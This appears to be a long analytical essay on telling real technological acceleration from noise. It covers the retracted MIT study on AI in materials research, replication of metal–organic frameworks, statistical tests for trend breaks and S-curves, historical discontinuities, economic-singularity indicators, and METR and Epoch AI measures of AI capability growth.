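On 16 May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn and contacted The Quarterly Journal of Economics, where Toner-Rodgers had submitted it. Acemoglu and his colleague David Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers thanks in the paper for their guidance, said that they had taken their concerns to MIT and that nobody should rely on the findings. Citing student privacy laws, MIT did not disclose the outcome of its internal review, but said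 that the author was no longer at the university. AI tools may still affect materials research, but this paper is no evidence of how much.

By then the number had been circulating for six months. The technology news site The Decoder had reported it in *AI supported research discovers 44% more new materials than conventional teams*, and Slashdot (2024), a technology discussion site, had put it in a headline. A widely shared essay, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, had cited it as evidence that AI might already be speeding up science. Some of these outlets handled the correction well. The essay carried a notice from the day after MIT's statement, and The Decoder ran a second article, *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*.

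The 44% figure then reappeared without its source. In January 2026, *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), in the trade magazine R&D World, credited Cypris R&D Intelligence with the finding that "AI-assisted researchers are generating 44% more material discoveries" than people who work in the traditional way. Cypris began by selling patent reports and now sells research software, according to *How Cypris evolved from selling patent reports to agentic R&D intelligence* (Buntz, 2026). The R&D World article does not name a study, but its wording is close to that of Toner-Rodgers's abstract, which reads "AI-assisted researchers discover 44% more materials".

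This is very probably the same figure, because the number, the phrase "AI-assisted researchers" and the quantity described all match. A different study could have produced the same result, and only Cypris could confirm this by naming its source. If the figure is the same, a disavowed claim about one unnamed company was being presented as a general fact about AI within nine months of MIT's statement. Readers can learn of a correction by checking a claim's citation, but R&D World gave none for this number.

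### How often does anyone make a material again?

The LK-99 and Toner-Rodgers cases are also selected, because both became famous for going wrong. A better way to learn what usually happens to a claim is to pick claims at random and follow them. Agrawal, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Does repeat synthesis in materials chemistry obey a power law?*, did this for metal–organic frameworks, porous crystals made of metal atoms joined by carbon-based molecules. They took 130 at random from a database of more than 4,700, all first reported between 2007 and 2013. In the papers from before 2019 that cited the original reports, they found no sign that anyone had made 115 of the 130 again.

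*Examination of Replicate Syntheses of Metal Organic Frameworks* (Sholl, 2026), by one of the team, extended the search to the end of 2024, when the materials were 11 to 17 years old. Of the 130 materials, 108 (83%) still had no reported repeat, 12 had one, and 10 had two or more. A single material accounted for 18 of the 58 repeats. There was about one reported repeat for every hundred citations, though the original papers had been cited about 46 times each on average.

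A material that nobody has made again is not necessarily a mistake. Sholl thinks the simplest explanation is lack of interest, since chemists have an enormous number of possible materials to make and get more credit for new ones. Some may have tried to repeat a material and failed without reporting it, and others probably succeeded without reporting it, for example as a step towards a new variant. The sample covers only one class of materials. Sholl suspects that other classes would show the same pattern, but nobody has done the equivalent count.

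Computer calculations can make up for some of the missing experiments. Sholl checked whether density functional theory, the standard approximate method for computing a material's properties, gave nearly the same crystal volume as the original report. This supported another 22 of the materials, but for about two thirds of the 130, the original report is still the only direct evidence.

Two other results suggest how many untested claims might fail. The journal Organic Syntheses has chemists repeat each procedure before publication. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (Reeves-McLaren, 2026) reports that the journal rejected 7.5% of submissions between 2010 and 2016 because they could not be reproduced. The failure rate elsewhere may be higher, since these chemists knew that someone would check their work. Sholl also cites a review of over 1,000 claims about immunity in fruit flies. It identified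 45 that nobody had retested, and a large fraction of those failed when retested. Fruit-fly immunity is very different from crystal chemistry, so this is only weak evidence that untested claims may be less reliable than tested ones.

### Drawing a fairer sample

The most important step is to decide what goes into the sample before looking at the results. The sampling frame, the full set of cases to draw from, might be every paper a journal published in one year. For crystals, it could be the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, which gains about 12,000 entries a year. A researcher could draw 100 at random from each year's additions and ask the same questions about each. The sample would still leave out work that never reached the database, but nobody would have chosen the entries for being exciting.

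The work presented at a conference is also a reasonable sample of a field. In *AI is not taking over material science (for now)*, a materials researcher who blogs as titotal describes attending a conference on computational methods and counting what people presented. The conference had about 250 attendees, 25 talks and 122 posters. About a quarter of the talks were fully about machine learning, and about a quarter of the posters involved it. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, came up only in two offhand jokes.

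This sample is better evidence than a list of favourite papers because it includes the other three quarters. titotal describes several advances from that group that a search for AI breakthroughs alone would have missed, including a sevenfold speed-up of a compute-intensive kind of simulation and the identification of a new phase of magnetism.

The census still has limits. The post is undated, but its references suggest 2025, and language models change quickly enough that its findings may be out of date. The census covers one conference, which was devoted to developing methods rather than using them, and the organisers invited most of the speakers. titotal also reports missing a few posters. Presentations don't show everything that people use, either. Most colleagues in titotal's office already used chatbots for simple programming, but nobody thought this worth a talk. A single census also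 can't give a growth rate. Even if someone repeated it every year with 122 posters each time, the share would have to change by about eleven percentage points between two years before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Counting attempts would supply the denominator that lists of breakthroughs lack. Robotic laboratories make this easier because their software can log every experiment. Rock-Torcivia reports that Radical AI, a New York company whose laboratory can make and examine more than 25 alloys a day, records its failed experiments as well as its successes. If such companies published the totals, outsiders could see whether the number of useful alloys per hundred attempts was rising or the robots were only making more attempts. The company has a commercial reason to keep the data private, so funders may have to require publication.

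Following a cohort means choosing a group of claims from the same period and checking all of them at set times afterwards. One could ask after two, five and ten years whether an independent group has made the material, whether it met its performance target, and whether anyone sells a product that contains it. The success rate is then calculated over all the original claims, including those that have been forgotten.

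The follow-up has to be long. Of the 58 repeats in Sholl's sample, 34 came in the last six years of the search, when the materials were already at least five years old. Commercial use can take even longer. *Next breakthrough material being created now* (UC Santa Barbara, 2022) describes an article by three of the university's professors, who argue that the big advance from a new material often comes decades after the research. Cohorts should therefore be compared at the same age. Materials from 2015 will almost always look more successful today than those from 2023 because they have had eight more years.

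The Genesis Mission, a US government programme to use AI for scientific discovery, offers a suitable cohort. Chemical Processing reported in 2026 that the programme had made 278 awards from about 5,000 applications. Officials chose these projects for their promise, but before anyone knew the results, so following all 278 would avoid the selection that happens once results are known. One team, at Tulane University in New Orleans, has nine months and $750,000 to show that AI can speed up the search for superconductors. By March 2027 it hopes to have used AI to identify at least a handful of existing materials that superconduct.

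Setting this goal in advance helps, because the team can't redefine success later without someone noticing. But "at least a handful" is vague, and finding a few superconductors would not by itself show that AI had sped up the search. To show that, the team would need to say beforehand how many materials it will test and how many superconductors it would expect to find without AI. It might, for example, test 50 of the AI's choices and 50 that an experienced chemist picked from the same database.

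Sholl proposes combining most of these remedies by having an automated laboratory try to remake all 130 of the metal–organic frameworks. Since he has already published the list, nobody could leave out the difficult ones. The attempt would show how reliable the original reports were and how well the robots work, although any single failure could be due to either a faulty report or the robots.

### Lists of AI failures

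People who doubt that AI is progressing quickly have lists with the same faults. titotal criticises both sides for following the "breaking news", with enthusiasts pointing to a stream of achievements and sceptics to a stream of mistakes. Suppose a chatbot answers ten million questions a day and makes a ridiculous mistake once in every 100,000 answers. That is 100 mistakes a day, and people will share the funniest. If use then grows tenfold while the error rate halves, there will be 500 a day, so the list of failures will grow faster even though the chatbot has become more reliable.

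News editors also select stories of disappointment. *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* says that chatbots' inability to count the letter R in "strawberry" was well known, while large gains on advanced science questions went mostly unnoticed. The day after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, with much better scores on several difficult tests, readers could find headlines in four major outlets suggesting that AI progress was slowing. These examples were chosen to make a point, and the same essay relied on the 44% figure.

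A reported failure is much more informative when we know how many cases were tried. titotal describes a machine-learned component for density functional theory that Google DeepMind released in 2021. When another group tested it on a wider set of materials, it gave fairly accurate answers for about 70% and no answer for the other 30%. A chemist can use those numbers to decide whether the tool is worth trying, but they apply only to that version. To find out whether such tools are improving, someone would have to test later tools on the same materials.

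## How can a real acceleration be told from noise?

Even when the sample is fair and the scale is sound, data points scatter around their trend, and that scatter can look like acceleration. Suppose the cost of a battery falls by about 7% a year for two decades and then by 12% a year for three years. The faster decline could reflect a lasting change in the rate of improvement or only chance variation.

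### Comparing a straight line with its rivals

A careful researcher chooses the series, dates and method before looking at the data. Epoch AI, for example, decided in advance to judge its rival curves for AI progress mainly on forecasts up to six months ahead. Choosing in advance matters because the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. If someone tests 20 unrelated series, none of which has accelerated, a 5% risk of a false alarm on each gives a 64% chance of finding at least one "acceleration".

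If the quantity has a true zero, the next step is to take logarithms and fit the straight line that minimises the sum of the squared gaps between line and data. The line's slope estimates the growth rate, and the gaps show how noisy the series is.

The researcher then fits alternatives to the same data, such as a line with a sudden bend, a smooth upward curve and an S-curve. These usually fit better than the straight line even if growth was constant, because their extra parameters (adjustable numbers) let them fit the noise more closely. A straight line has two parameters, a level and a slope. A line with one bend also has a second slope and the date of the bend, which makes four.

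The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this by adding a penalty for each parameter. For ordinary curve fitting it is

BIC = n ln(SSE/n) + p ln n,

where n is the number of observations, SSE is the sum of squared gaps, and p is the number of parameters. The curve with the lowest score wins. With 20 observations, each parameter adds about 3 points, so the two extra parameters of a bent line add 6. The bent line has to cut the squared error by about 26% to make up for this. If it cuts the error by only 20%, it will look better on the chart and still lose. With 100 observations, a cut of 9% is enough. The penalty is probably too lenient for bends, since a free choice of date gives more room to chase noise than an ordinary parameter does.

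Finally, the researcher compares how well the curves forecast data they were not fitted to. They might fit each curve to the first ten years, forecast the rest, add one year to the fitted data, and repeat until the series runs out. A curve that has fitted the noise in the old data will usually forecast badly, because the new data contain different noise.

### Searching for the date of a break

The simplest test for a structural break, the Chow test, requires a date chosen in advance. A researcher might hypothesize that battery costs fell faster after a factory opened in 2015. They would fit one line to the whole series, then separate lines to the years before and after 2015, and check whether the separate lines reduce the error by more than chance would.

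Most people make the mistake of testing for a break where they have already seen a bend. This is in effect trying every date and keeping the strongest result, which is often impressive even in pure noise. The standard remedy, described in Bruce Hansen's *Structural Breaks* (2012), is to test every date in the middle 70% of the series and compare the largest test statistic with a higher threshold. If only one parameter can change, the threshold for significance at the 1% level rises from 6.63 to 12.16.

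Hansen applies this to a model that forecasts US economic output, with quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The test result was largest at one date, where it reached 27. If someone had chosen that date beforehand, a result this large would occur by chance about once in 3,000 times. Allowing for the search over dates raises the chance to about 1 in 120. But the thresholds that allow for the search are accurate only for long series, so Hansen also simulated data of the same length with no break. In 10.6% of the simulations the result was at least as large, so the evidence for a break was not significant even at the 10% level.

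The date was uncertain too. The best estimate was the end of 1980, but one method gave a 90% range of 1979 to 1982, and a more cautious one gave 1981 to 2011.

This search skips the last 15% of the series because a few points aren't enough to estimate a slope reliably, but claims of acceleration usually concern those years. Tests designed for the end of a series compare the model's recent errors with its errors over every earlier stretch of the same length, so they need a long earlier record.

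### How much data a test needs

A real acceleration is easy to miss in a short series. In the table, a quantity grows at 7% a year up to a date named in advance, and faster after that. The table shows how fast it must grow after that date for a standard test at the 5% level to detect the change four times out of five. The noise is typically 10% a year and comes in two kinds. A one-off error, such as a bad measurement, affects only its own year, while a lasting shock, such as a better production method, also moves every later value.

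| Years of data on each side of the break | Growth needed with one-off errors | Growth needed with lasting shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21% | 28% |
| 10 | 12% | 21% |
| 20 | 9% | 17% |

With five years of data on each side of the change, the growth rate has to triple or quadruple before the test will reliably detect it. These figures are optimistic, because they assume that the researcher knows how noisy the series is and doesn't have to search for the date of the change. So failing to find a significant acceleration in a short series is often only weak evidence that growth was constant.

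More data help less when shocks last. Extending the data from five years to twenty lowers the required growth from 21% to 9% with one-off errors, but only from 28% to 17% with lasting shocks, so it matters which kind of noise real technologies have.

### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

A test can also miss a coming slowdown. A logistic curve follows the equation

dy/dt = ky(1 − y/K),

where y is the quantity, k its initial growth rate and K its ceiling. The exponential that the curve follows at first is E = Ce^(kt), where C is a constant. The exact solution is

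y = E/(1 + E/K).

Multiplying out gives y + yE/K = E, so E − y = yE/K. Dividing by E then gives

(E − y)/E = y/K.

The logistic curve therefore lies below its matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. The gap is 5% at 5% of the ceiling and 50% at half the ceiling. The growth rate falls by the same percentage, so growth that began at 7% a year is still about 6.65% when the curve reaches 5% of the ceiling. Even with twenty years of data on each side, the tests in the table could not reliably detect a change this small.

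The ceiling may still be quite close. From 5% of the ceiling, the curve reaches its midpoint after a little more than four of its original doubling times, or about two years for a quantity that doubles every six months. An exponential extrapolated from the 5% point will be only 5% too high after one doubling time, but 75% too high after four.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that the problem can be worse for other sigmoids (S-shaped curves). In the logistic equation, the growth rate falls from the start, so perfect data would reveal the ceiling. But a process might grow at a constant rate until it reaches half its ceiling and only then slow down. Even infinitely many perfect measurements below 0.5 would then be the same whether the ceiling was 1 or 5.

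A fitted S-curve tends to level off too early and too low. According to the review *Forecasting* (2020), it flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. Sandberg and colleagues saw this in a simulated epidemic, where the estimated midpoint kept moving later as the forecast date did, until the real midpoint arrived. In July 2020, a published S-curve model predicted about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many cases. Forecasters of "peak oil" have likewise said for decades that global production was about to peak, but it kept rising, even though the amount of oil is finite.

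In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted several curves to METR's data on AI time horizons and concluded that capabilities would plateau in the near future. The S-shaped curve fitted best, but the comparison used the same data the curves were fitted to. The paper also acknowledges that its comparison with METR's exponential is not rigorous, because its own model has more parameters. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reproduces METR's chart as last updated in May 2026, and the chart still shows an exponential rise. Three months is too short to rule out a plateau, but no new data support the forecast yet.

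An exponential fit to early data makes it reasonable to expect another doubling or so. It provides very little evidence about whether growth has a ceiling, and an S-curve fitted to the same data is hardly more useful for estimating where that ceiling is.

### Forecasting the past

Researchers test how far technological trends can be trusted by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) did this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* for the unit costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. Each series covered 10 to 39 years.

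Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas for forecasting costs. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year; under Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. A formula by the economist William Nordhaus, which combined the two, fitted the old data well but made such large and erratic errors on new data that they dropped it from the final comparison. Formulas with too many parameters typically fail this way, and a comparison on old data alone would not have revealed the problem.

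The two laws perform similarly because production has grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20%, and cumulative production doubles every three years. Cost then falls by about 7% a year, and both laws fit perfectly. Their predictions differ only if production growth changes. If cumulative production starts doubling every six years, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall by less than 4% a year, while Moore's still predicts 7%. A smooth exponential trend over time is therefore weak evidence that a technology improves regardless of how much of it people make. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found that Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's.

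Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how large forecasting errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

this year's value = last year's value + drift + shock.

The drift is the average yearly change. Shocks last in this model, because each year starts from wherever the previous one ended. The expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, with the drift estimated from m past yearly changes, is proportional to

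τ + τ²/m.

The τ term comes from new shocks that pile up after the forecast is made. The τ²/m term comes from the error in the estimated drift, which accumulates with each year ahead. If m is 5, the sum of the two terms is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for one twenty years ahead. The typical forecast error is proportional to the square root of this sum, so it is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one.

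Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they would be with independent shocks. The model matched the data once they allowed each shock to carry over partly into the next year, so that good years tend to follow good years. This carryover makes three good years in a row less surprising, and therefore even weaker evidence of a new trend.

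They illustrated the method with solar panels, whose cost had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. They estimated a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. If the shocks were independent, that chance would be a little over 1% by the same formulas.

These formulas can also be used to test for acceleration. Suppose a technology's cost is as noisy as that of solar panels, and someone forecasts it three years ahead from ten past yearly changes. The actual cost would have to be less than half the forecast to fall outside the 95% range. A cost 20% or 30% below the forecast would be normal variation.

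Trends sometimes break, but Farmer and Lafond found that the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Forecasts also improved when they used more past data, up to the tested maximum of 16 yearly changes. One would expect this if growth rates are fairly stable, since old data would otherwise mislead. But most of the series were too short to show whether this was the right model for any single technology. Farmer and Lafond also dropped the 13 technologies without clear improvement, some of which might have stalled, so progress probably looks a little more dependable in this sample than it really is.

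The results support Basnet and Magee's modest claim that many technologies improve exponentially, though at very different rates. In Farmer and Lafond's data, transistor costs fell by about 40% a year and milk costs by about 2%. Computing may have accelerated, since Farmer and Lafond cite studies that, like Kurzweil's, find faster-than-exponential improvement over long periods.

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress. In Farmer and Lafond's sample, progress was slightly slower than predicted at horizons beyond about eleven years. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a later test on six energy technologies, in which both experts and statistical models tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred. An acceleration would produce consistent errors in this direction. But the six technologies come from one sector and may share causes, such as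 subsidies, so they may amount to fewer than six independent cases.

### Sudden jumps

Some breaks in a trend are single jumps. To compare jumps across fields, the research group AI Impacts measured them in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and one invention raised it by 200 more than expected, the jump equals 100 years of progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the group's findings for 37 or 38 technological trends, some going back thousands of years.

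Ten events clearly put some trend more than 100 years ahead of schedule: the Pyramid of Djoser, the oversized steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile, nuclear weapons, and the superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇. Five more clearly put a trend between 10 and 100 years ahead.

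Superconductors are the one case from materials science. Mercury, the first known superconductor, was found in 1911 to superconduct below 4.2 K. Physicists believed nothing could superconduct above about 30 K until a ceramic reached roughly that temperature in 1986. The next year, YBa₂Cu₃O₇ passed 90 K. An earlier post, *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015), put the jump at about 150 years of progress at the previous rate.

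This figure depends on whether the baseline is linear or exponential. A rise from 4.2 K to 30 K in 75 years is about a third of a degree a year, so another 60 degrees equals roughly 175 years of progress. But if the earlier rise was exponential, temperatures were doubling about every 26 years, and the same threefold jump equals only about 40 years. Similarly, the first nuclear weapons represented about 6,000 years of progress if one counts doublings of explosive power per kilogram, but about three million years on a linear baseline.

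The Great Eastern shows that a jump can nearly disappear when it is measured against a hyperbolic baseline. The ship was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ships to grow linearly or exponentially. But British warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and on that baseline the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbolic trend did not continue, and by many measures it took about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship.

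A measure can also jump while the underlying technology improves steadily. Aeroplanes gained speed and range fairly steadily after 1903, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When it did, in 1919, they were already about four times as fast as the best liners. Anyone following aeroplane speed and range separately could have predicted the jump. Scores may jump in the same way on benchmarks that give credit only for completing a whole task.

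About a third of the trends had at least one clear jump of over a century's worth of progress, and such jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress. Grace treats the one-third figure as an upper bound at best, because the team picked many of the trends hoping to find jumps. A given trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any year. The team found no substantial jumps in the two AI trends it checked, chess and image recognition.

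At a quick count, 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. Superconductors are an example, and related ceramics had raised their record temperature to about 125 K by 1988. If the pattern holds, a genuine jump is a reason to look for faster growth afterwards. Grace cautions that someone should check the pattern before relying on it.

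### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus, whose cost formula had forecast badly, later devised tests for acceleration in the whole economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017), he defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year and asks whether improvements in computing could push growth that high.

In his model, the answer depends on how easily computers and software, which he calls information capital, can replace other inputs such as labour. If replacing labour is difficult, it remains the bottleneck, and better computers eventually make almost no difference to growth. If computers and software can easily replace other inputs, they take over more and more of production, and growth keeps speeding up because the economy can produce more of them. In one simulation of easy replacement, the technology improves by 10%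 a year, and growth looks unremarkable for decades before it exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years.

Nordhaus derived six signs that should appear as such a singularity approaches, and checked them mostly against US data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of the six and adds others, for a total of 12 indicators. The table compares the two studies on Nordhaus's six signs.

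| Sign | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | No test, because timely estimates are hard to get |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | Negative | No test, because the ratio could move either way |
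| Information capital's share of all capital is rising | Positive, but over a century away | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | No test yet, for lack of regular data |

Productivity growth is the most direct of these signs, and Nordhaus found that it had peaked in the 1950s and averaged about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014. Capital's share of income was rising by almost half a percentage point a year. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when that share passes 80%, which at this rate would happen around 2100. That date shows how far away the threshold was in 2015, but it is a poor forecast of when the economy might cross it, because it assumes there will be no acceleration, which is the question being tested.

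The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses a method similar to the one above. For each indicator, it fits a trend to data from before 2020, usually starting in 1997, and simulates thousands of possible later values, allowing for noise that carries over from one period to the next. It counts a current value in the top 20% of the simulations as mild evidence of a transformation and one in the top 5% as strong evidence. In July 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The Lab concludes that there is no decisive evidence.

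Six of the 12 indicators reach at least the "mild" level, compared with the two or three expected by chance. This doesn't necessarily show acceleration, because the indicators overlap and the simulations start from each trend's level in 2010 and stay flat after that. An indicator that keeps rising at its old rate will therefore eventually count as strong evidence. Both of the "strong" indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuing long upward trends, so they don't show that anything has sped up.

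The indicators that would define an economic singularity have hardly moved. Output growth is near its historical average, and neither measure of productivity growth shows a break. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported in Fortune in February that a "liftoff" was under way after productivity growth doubled in 2025. A real liftoff would produce at least one strong year, but ordinary noise also does so fairly often. A real acceleration in AI could also take years to affect national statistics, so these tests are better at confirming a transformation than at giving early warning of one.

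## Is progress in machine learning exponential, and has it sped up?

Economic statistics respond slowly to new technology, so measuring the pace of progress in machine learning requires tests of the models themselves. The two best-known series are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The time horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and both series have risen faster since 2024. People disagree about why they sped up, how far the speed-up extends beyond coding and mathematics, and whether another speed-up began in late 2025.

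### How METR measures a time horizon

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning research. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, METR paid these people extra for speed or success. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or reached the eight-hour limit. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful people's times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so a slow person counts for less than in an ordinary average.) AI models then try the same tasks with no time limit.

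In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR next fits a logistic curve for each model to predict its chance of success from the length of the task. Suppose a model completes 98% of five-minute tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is four hours, and its 80% horizon is one hour.

The horizon describes how long the tasks take people. It doesn't mean the model works for four hours, or that it could do half of a programmer's four-hour jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are too unlike real work. A computer can score all of them, which leaves little room for judgement. None involve working with anyone else, and mistakes carry a penalty in only a few. METR acknowledges these differences.

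The differences between METR's tasks and real work are a serious problem for anyone who uses the chart to predict which jobs AI can do, but a smaller one for estimating the growth rate. If a model's time horizon on real work were always a fifth of its horizon on METR's tasks, both would double equally often. The growth rate would be misleading only if that fraction were changing.

### Version 1.1 and the shortage of long tasks

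In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its estimates, which uses 228 tasks instead of 170. The table shows the doubling times, with METR's uncertainty ranges for the period since 2023.

| Period | Doubling time, older version | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Yearly growth, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 7-fold |
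| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The long-run doubling time stayed the same, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. But the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, mainly because METR had changed the tasks. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% shorter than before, while GPT-5's was 55% longer, which made the trend steeper. METR considers the new set an improvement but thinks it probably measures a slightly different quantity. The choice of tasks alone can therefore shift the doubling time by about a month.

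The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. GPT-5's horizon is about three and a half hours, but the estimate ranges from two hours to eight. The long tasks are a particular weakness, because METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that it thinks would take a person at least eight hours, and estimated the rest.

Soon afterwards, the best models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, which left little evidence of where its success rate drops below half. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* reports that the best model reached 17 hours in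 April, and that METR then said it could no longer measure the horizon accurately with its existing methods. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes in March 2023, so the best model's horizon had doubled eight times in a little over three years, or about every four and a half months.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that Anthropic's Mythos model had outgrown the old tasks only at the 50% success level. The tasks were still useful at 80% or 95%, where there was plenty of room for improvement. He also considers 50% a low bar, since people usually need software that works reliably.

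METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published its update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

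### Testing for a speed-up in 2024

Epoch AI's April 2026 study tested whether growth had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. The researchers compared eight curves. Because they took the logarithm of the time horizon first, a straight line means the horizon grows exponentially.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies for the horizon's doubling time |
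|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Two separate lines | a + bt for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group |
| Line with at most one bend | a + bt, with a new slope after the bend | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Shortens slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Shortens, but never reaches zero |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Shortens, faster if p is larger |
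| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Halves at regular intervals |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Reaches zero at date t₀ |

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. Companies train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

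The researchers judged each curve by how well it forecast later models' results, refitting it as they added each new model to the data. The first forecasts for the time horizon used models released up to January 2024. The researchers also prepared the data in four ways, partly so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress, and checked whether leaving out any one model would change which curve forecast best.

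On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the two separate lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several curves with a continuously rising growth rate predicted individual measures nearly as well, so we can't tell from the data whether growth sped up once or is still accelerating. The difference matters because an intelligence explosion would require the growth rate to keep rising.

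On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Models taking this benchmark have only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their training on such conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a change. *WeirdML Time Horizons* likewise finds that a single curve fits the benchmark very well from June 2023 to February 2026, although it relies on a language model's guesses of how long people would need for the tasks.

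An earlier analysis by Epoch AI seemed to put the change too early for reasoning models to have caused it. Epoch fitted a line with one bend to the 17 record ECI scores between December 2021 and December 2025. The best-fitting date for the bend was 8 April 2024, when growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The bent line did modestly better than a straight one on the Bayesian information criterion, scoring 47.0 against 50.4 (lower is better). The 90% range for the bend's date ended in August 2024, a month before the first reasoning models came out.

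The early date may result from the method, because the two halves of a bent line have to meet and so can't show a sudden jump. In a later analysis, Epoch AI again fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning line started almost 5 points above the other and, extended backwards, crosses it in early February 2024. A jump in September followed by faster growth could therefore easily appear as a bend several months earlier when the two halves have to meet.

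That later analysis, which uses data up to 1 September 2026, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year with reasoning models and 6 points a year with other models. By Epoch AI's rule that the time horizon doubles for every 5 points, those rates mean a doubling about every four months and every ten months, respectively. The rule comes from comparing these scores with METR's time horizons, so the agreement with METR's recent figures is not independent confirmation.

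### Why did progress speed up?

One explanation is that reinforcement learning permanently raised the rate at which companies can improve models. Another is that it gave a large but temporary boost because companies had spent so little on it before. *METR time horizons now 10x year* takes the second view and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of computing costs.

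Suppose a company uses 99 units of computing power on basic training, in which the model learns to predict text, and 1 unit on reinforcement learning. Increasing the reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Another tenfold increase raises the total from 109 units to 199. After that, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the total.

Some companies may have used up much of this cheap growth by mid-2025. Epoch AI estimates in its data notes that reinforcement learning used about 10% as much computing power as basic training for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and between 10% and 100% as much for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. Yet progress continued at about the same pace for at least another year. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI in August 2025. If growth had then returned to 6 points a year, the record would have been about 156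 by September 2026, but it was 162.5. The slowdown may still come, but it is already late if it was expected as soon as reinforcement learning became a major expense.

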